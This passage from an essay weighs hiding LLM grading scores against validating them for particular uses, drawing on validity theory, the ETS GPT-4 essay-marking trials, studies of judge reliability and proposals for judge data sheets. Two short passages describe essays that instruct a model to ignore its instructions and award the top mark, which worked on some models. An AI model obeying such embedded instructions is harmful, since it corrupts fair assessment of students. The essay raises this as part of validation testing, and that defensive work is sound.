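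Keeping a model's scores private can, however, reduce the errors that graders share. If thirty teachers see the same mistaken 7.8, it pulls all their marks in the same direction, and averaging the marks won't remove the error. If they each interpret a written comment instead, some of their errors will cancel out. This helps a conference that collects several reviews of each paper, but not a student whose essay only one teacher marks.

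A hidden score can also influence decisions by determining which applicants people see and in what order. Suppose a hiring tool scores 400 applicants and shows a recruiter the ten with the highest scores, without the numbers. The recruiter can't anchor on a number, but the tool has already eliminated 390 people. Even among the ten, the recruiter may favour whoever comes first. A rule against showing scores would therefore also have to cover sorting and shortlisting, for example by requiring that all applicants be listed alphabetically. That would remove most of the tool's commercial value, so employers would have a strong reason to resist it. The SCHUFA ruling may be more effective here than a rule about what the recruiter sees, because it concerns how strongly the decision draws on the score.

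The hardest objection to answer is that restricting scores removes a way of finding errors. Independent testing of COMPAS found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Other researchers disputed what this showed about bias, but they could argue with data because the program had produced scores that anyone could compare with later arrests. If it had written a paragraph about each defendant instead, someone would first have had to decide which paragraphs counted as predictions of crime.

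Prose judgments can also be tested. Biswas and colleagues checked their review system by planting 783 errors in published papers and having a language model judge whether each review had found the error. The full system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. This test measures how well the reviews catch specific faults, which is what AAAI wanted from them. A comparison of ratings might reveal whether a model systematically undervalued papers from one field, but this test would not.

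A school can avoid much of this loss by hiding the score instead of abolishing it. The software would mark every essay and store the marks where auditors could compare them with the teachers' marks, but the teacher would see only the comments. This works only if someone carries out the audit and nobody uses the stored marks in decisions, for example through a dashboard that ranks classes.

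## The case for validating scores by their use

Hiding a model's marks from teachers prevents them from relying on bad marks, but it also deprives them of useful ones. Supporters of validation would have the school decide how it wants to use the marks, test whether they are good enough for that use, and show them to teachers only if they are. Marks that aren't good enough for grading might still help identify essays that need a second reader.

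### An argument for each use

Exam companies have faced this problem for decades, because their scores help decide who gets into university or qualifies as a teacher. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) sets out the *argument-based approach*, in which testers validate a particular interpretation or use of a score rather than the test itself.

Testers first write down each step from the score to the decision, with the assumptions behind it. They then look for evidence for and against those assumptions. Suppose the school admits students to an advanced writing class if a model gives their essay at least 7.5. The bus essay scored 7.8, so its author would get a place, but the decision is justified only if four steps hold.

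| Step | What the school assumes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model applied the school's criteria to this essay | The mark stays at 7.8 after someone removes the only evidence |
| Generalisation | The student would get a similar mark on another run or for another essay | The student's next essay gets 5.9 |
| Extrapolation | The mark reflects how well the student writes outside the test | Students with high marks write poor coursework |
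| Decision | The rule gives places to those who benefit most, and is fair | Students just below 7.5 would have benefited as much |

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply this approach to tests of AI models. Following Kane, they compare the steps of the argument to the spans of a bridge, because one weak step can make the whole argument fail.

When a step fails, testers can narrow the claim instead of giving up the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image-recognition programs. When other researchers rebuilt the collection with new photographs, the programs did 11% to 14% worse but ranked in the same order. ImageNet scores are therefore poor estimates of how often a program will be right elsewhere, but good evidence of which program is better.

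Agreement with people can also support one claim and not another. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) distinguishes three measures: the average gap between a model's scores and people's, in which positive and negative gaps cancel out; the average size of the gap, regardless of direction; and how closely the rankings match.

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Average gap | Average size of gap | Rank correlation |
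|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | – | – | – |
| Model X | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model Y | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Model X's scores could be used to pick the prizewinner, but too many students would pass if the same scores decided who passes. The average of Model Y's scores matches the true class average exactly, even though they rank students no better than chance.

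In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that validity should not cover use. The word has, in Cizek's view, come to cover two incompatible questions: whether a score means what it is supposed to mean, and whether people should use it for a given purpose. The school has to answer both, whatever it calls them. A mark could measure argument perfectly and still be a bad way to allocate places, for example if the class is meant for students who need help with argument.

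### How exam researchers apply it to generative AI

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, set out the evidence an exam company would need before using a language model to mark essays. They work for ETS, the testing company behind the GRE and TOEFL. Its older marking program, e-rater, predicts human marks by combining measures of features that experts chose, such as grammar and organisation. Testers can look up those features and their weights, but a language model that marks from a prompt has no such list and may not have been fitted to human marks.

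Casabianca and colleagues therefore want more evidence for a language model's scores than for e-rater's. They say testers should record which prompts they tried, re-mark the same essays over time, and have experts review marks at every level of the scale. They also recommend testing unusual essays, including ones that tell the model to ignore its instructions and award the top mark, which worked on some of the models the researchers tried.

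A trial compared GPT-4's marks with human marks on essays from three exams. The table shows their agreement as quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Exam | Essays | GPT-4 and human | e-rater and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE (graduate school admission) | 569 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Praxis Core (teacher training) | 357 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| TOEFL (English as a foreign language) | 246 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

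GPT-4 was clearly worse than e-rater on the first two exams. On TOEFL the two were close, and GPT-4 did better still on a smaller set of essays that two people had marked. The two people's marks correlated at 0.70, while GPT-4's correlated at 0.79 with the second person's. The average of GPT-4's and e-rater's marks reached 0.84. GPT-4 is now old and the TOEFL sample was small, but the same model, marking essays for the same company, performed differently on different exams. A school can't assume that a model that marks one kind of essay well will mark another kind well.

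### What a rating should show

A rating should stay about the same when someone repeats the request, rewords the prompt or switches to a new version of the model. How much variation is acceptable depends on the use. Suppose the school marks some essays many times and finds that a model's marks for the same essay have a standard deviation of 0.6. The model then gives one student 7.2 and another 7.8. Both marks contain random error, so the standard error of the difference is

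√(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85

The difference is 0.6, which is smaller than its standard error. If the model's long-run average score were the same for both essays, a gap at least this large would still appear about half the time. The school has no good reason to give the prize to the second student.

If the model marked each essay eight times and the school averaged the marks, the standard error would fall to 0.85 / √8 = 0.3. A gap of 0.6 would then be hard to explain by chance, though the model could still be consistently wrong.

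Exam companies can detect changes between versions with *trend scoring*, a method they use with human markers. Markers score the same set of old essays again in each session. If those marks rise, the marking has become more generous, whereas a rise only in the marks for new essays could mean that students have improved.

A rating should also change when the quality does. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested this with sets of answers that met from none to five of a task's requirements. Each answer kept everything in the one below it and met one more requirement, and the researchers matched the answers for length. They also gave the judges pairs of identical answers, which should always tie. They call a preference between identical answers *dark current*, after the signal a light sensor produces in the dark.

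One of their judges, Qwen2.5-32B, sometimes preferred one of two equally good answers that differed only in wording. When the researchers told it to be stricter about declaring a winner, it stopped doing so. But it also began to declare ties between answers that differed by one requirement, though it still detected a difference of five. The instruction made the judge more cautious without making it better at telling answers apart. A school that tested only for false preferences would have missed this and concluded that the new prompt was simply better.

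The test also has to include hard cases. In *SciIntBench* (2026), two models judged whether AI responses complied with the norms of research integrity. They agreed on 96.3% of responses overall, but on 92.4% of responses to prompts the researchers classed as covert. Two models can share a mistake, so three people also labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five types of prompt. Covert prompts again produced the least agreement, both among the people and between the people and the models. A random sample with few covert prompts could have hidden this lower agreement.

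### What a rubric total should show

Each criterion in a rubric needs its own evidence, because a few criteria may cause many of the errors. In Zhu's test with science checklists, 5 of the 130 points accounted for 25 of the model's 85 errors. Someone could rewrite those five points after seeing results for each one, but a single accuracy figure for the whole rubric would not show which points to rewrite.

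A teacher could remove the evidence from the bus essay and have the model mark it again. The evidence score should fall and the style score stay about the same. If every score fell together, they would probably all reflect a single overall judgment of the essay.

If the total is meant to predict later grades, the school should test the weights on students whose results it didn't use to choose them, and compare their predictions with those from equal weights. If the weights express the school's values instead, the school can count how many decisions would change under other reasonable weights. The choice of weights matters much less if two students in a hundred would lose their place than if thirty would.

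A pass mark needs a separate test, with a statistic that fits the question. Zhu found that the model's pass and fail decisions were right 96%, 93%, 90% and 92% of the time at pass marks of four, five, six and seven out of ten. The dependability index, a standard measure, was only 0.74, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.61 for the same decisions. Even for verdicts with no errors, it was between 0.54 and 0.68. The index compares marks by their squared distance from the pass mark, so it is not the probability of a correct decision, and someone who read it that way would have rejected a marker that made no errors.

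### What a confidence figure should show

Confidence figures need calibration and discrimination on the questions the user asks. A history teacher who wants to rely on a chatbot for dates should test it on dates, because a good record in mathematics may not carry over.

Suppose the teacher checks 100 answers that the chatbot marked 90% and finds that 80 are right. If the true rate were 90%, the teacher would expect 90 right answers, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. Only about once in 500 such tests would 80 or fewer be right, so the 90% claim fails.

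Now suppose the teacher checks only 20 answers and 16 are right. The share is again 80%, but a chatbot that was right 90% of the time would get 16 or fewer right in about 13% of such tests. The result is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%, so the teacher can't rule out either the claimed 90% or a rate as low as 60%.

Both calculations assume the errors are independent. If all 100 questions were about the same war, one misunderstanding could produce many of the errors, and the test would be weaker evidence than it seems.

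Testing whether confidence figures distinguish right answers from wrong ones requires enough of both. If 16 answers are right and 4 are wrong, a single wrong answer with an unusually high figure could change the result considerably. The teacher also has to include answers with different confidence figures.

### Correcting scores with human marks

A model that fails because it is consistently harsh or lenient may be easy to fix. Kucia and colleagues recommend having people mark a small sample of essays, calculating the model's average error and subtracting it from every mark the model gives. If the model's marks average 0.5 too high on the sample, the bus essay's 7.8 becomes 7.3.

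They also estimated how many essays it takes to detect such an error. Five or ten were typically enough, though these low figures are probably somewhat too low, because the researchers added essays five at a time and stopped as soon as the error became statistically detectable. At the other extreme, the overall marks of Llama 3.1 70B with a full rubric averaged only 0.05 points too low, an error that hardly needs correcting, and detecting it on one part of the data took 1,460 essays.

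Detecting an error also takes fewer essays than correcting it accurately. Llama's grammar marks were about a point too low on a five-point scale, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that this gap varied between essays with a standard deviation of about 0.6. The standard error of a correction based on five essays would then be 0.6 / √5 ≈ 0.27, so the correction could easily be wrong by half a point. With 36 essays, the standard error would be 0.1. With either sample size, individual marks would still typically be off by about 0.6 after the correction.

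The method depends on several assumptions:

- The sample resembles the essays that the model will mark. A correction from first-year essays may be wrong for final-year ones.
- The model's error is about the same for weak and strong essays. In the ETS trial, GPT-4's typical mark on the GRE and Praxis was a point too high for essays that people gave 1, 2 or 3, and a point too low for those they gave 6. Subtracting a point would fix the weak essays and make the strongest ones worse. A sloping correction would work better, but it takes more human marks to estimate.
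- The human marks are right on average, since any bias in them becomes part of the correction.
- The model doesn't change after the school has estimated its error.

Correcting for a model's average error does little when its errors go in both directions. Llama's marks for the content of essays by English learners averaged only 0.18 points too high, but they were typically off by 0.73. Subtracting 0.18 from every mark would leave most of that error. It would also leave the ranking unchanged, so it can't help a school that wants to find the best essay.

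### A data sheet for the judge

Several researchers want anyone who uses an LLM judge to publish the judge's test results, much as a manufacturer publishes a data sheet for a sensor. Usami and colleagues' data sheet would list how often the judge prefers one of two identical answers, how often its choice depends on the order of the answers, and the smallest difference in quality it can detect.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) also covers the purpose of the evaluation. Its five cards contain 45 questions about the context, the criteria, the pilot tests, the final set-up and the evidence that the judge works. Users have to explain whose values the criteria embed, what harm a wrong result could cause and, if the judge will stay in use, how they will maintain or retire it. One question is whether anyone should evaluate the concept at all. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that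 people often assume a judge validated in earlier studies will also work on a new task. They did not test whether filling in the cards leads to better judges.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows why such records matter. They had pairs of models debate which of two answers was better, and in one pairing accuracy rose by 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But the software counted any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A and didn't save the replies, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

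A school's data sheet could be much shorter. For the model that marked the bus essay, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approved use | Choosing which first-year essays get a second marker |
| Not tested for | Final grades, other subjects |
| Variation when repeated | Standard deviation of 0.6 |
| Average difference from two teachers | 0.5 too high, give or take 0.2 |
| Response to removing the main evidence | Mark fell for 31 of 40 essays |
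| Valid until | The supplier changes the model |

A teacher who read the sheet would know not to treat 7.8 and 7.2 as different. It would also give the student grounds for an appeal if the school used the mark as a final grade.

### Objections to validation

Many judgments have no agreed right answer. Two good teachers may disagree about the bus essay because one cares more about evidence, and testing can't show which of them the model should match. Defenders of validation can reply that some tests don't need a right answer. A mark should not depend on the order in which the model reads two essays, and it should fall when someone removes the evidence from an essay. The school can also claim something more modest, such as that the model predicts the average mark of its own teachers. If even that average means little because the teachers want different things, the answer to the question in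 *LLJ Cards* may be that the school shouldn't give a numerical score.

Human marks also contain errors, so a good model may look worse than it is when it disagrees with them. Yang and colleagues therefore report how well people agree with one another. On one set of answers, the best model's agreement with people was 0.75, compared with 0.92 among people, so the model had room to improve. On another set, the figures were 0.62 and 0.56, so further agreement with those people would prove little.

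Random errors in human marks average out over enough essays, but errors that markers share do not. In one of Kucia and colleagues' collections, the human marks correlated at 0.71 with essay length, compared with 0.47 for Llama's. The longer essays may have been better, but if the markers were too impressed by length, training the model to imitate them would make its marks worse while improving its agreement score.

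A new version of the model makes the old test results unreliable. This is a serious problem when a supplier withdraws the old version, because the school can't keep the model it tested. But the second test takes less work than the first, because the school already has the essays and the human marks and only has to compare the new version's scores with them. The school can also run a model on its own computers, so that the model changes only when the school decides to change it.

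The last objection is that people may trust a certificate without examining it. Porter's history makes this plausible, since people have often accepted a number because an official procedure produced it. A teacher who sees "validated" on a screen could defer to a score of 7.8 even when the validation was for another use. People who learned that an AI was overconfident also failed to make better use of its advice, so a teacher may not gain much from reading a data sheet. The sheet is more useful to whoever buys the software and decides which marks it displays. If the evidence supports using the scores only to choose essays for a second marker, the software can send those essays on without showing the score. Even a mark that passes every test could anchor the teacher's judgment, so the school might still want teachers to judge each essay before seeing the mark.

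### Whether models need different tests from people

Exam companies train human markers with annotated sample essays, require them to pass a test, and then mix essays with agreed marks into their work to check that they stay accurate. A model can take the same test, but passing it is weaker evidence, because a person who marks the samples correctly has probably understood the criteria, while a model may have matched the marks by relying on something else, such as length. A model might also give an essay full marks because the text contained an instruction to do so, which no trained marker would do.

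A model's mistakes also spread further. If one of a school's thirty teachers misunderstands the criteria, only one class is affected, whereas the same mistake by a model used for everyone affects all thirty. Adding more models may not solve the problem. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared the marks that two trained people and seven models gave to 120 pieces of writing by 30 learners of Chinese. It estimated that if each student wrote two stories and two emails, the average mark from two people would have a reliability of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for two models. The models differed less than the people in average strictness, but more in how they ranked the students.

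One person and two models together were more reliable than three models. For the emails, though, adding a second model to a team of one person and one model made the average less reliable, because the models then had two thirds of the weight. The study had few students, and its newest models date from around the start of 2025. But it gives a school a reason to test the combination of markers it plans to use, not just each marker separately.

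In other ways models are easier to test than teachers. A model can mark the bus essay a hundred times with no record of its earlier marks, while a teacher would recognise the essay the second time. A researcher can also change one sentence and see how the model's mark changes. Schools rarely ask their own teachers for this kind of evidence, but the claim that a student with 7.8 belongs in the advanced class needs the same support whoever gave the mark. A school that tested its teachers as thoroughly as its software might find that some of their marks fail the same tests.
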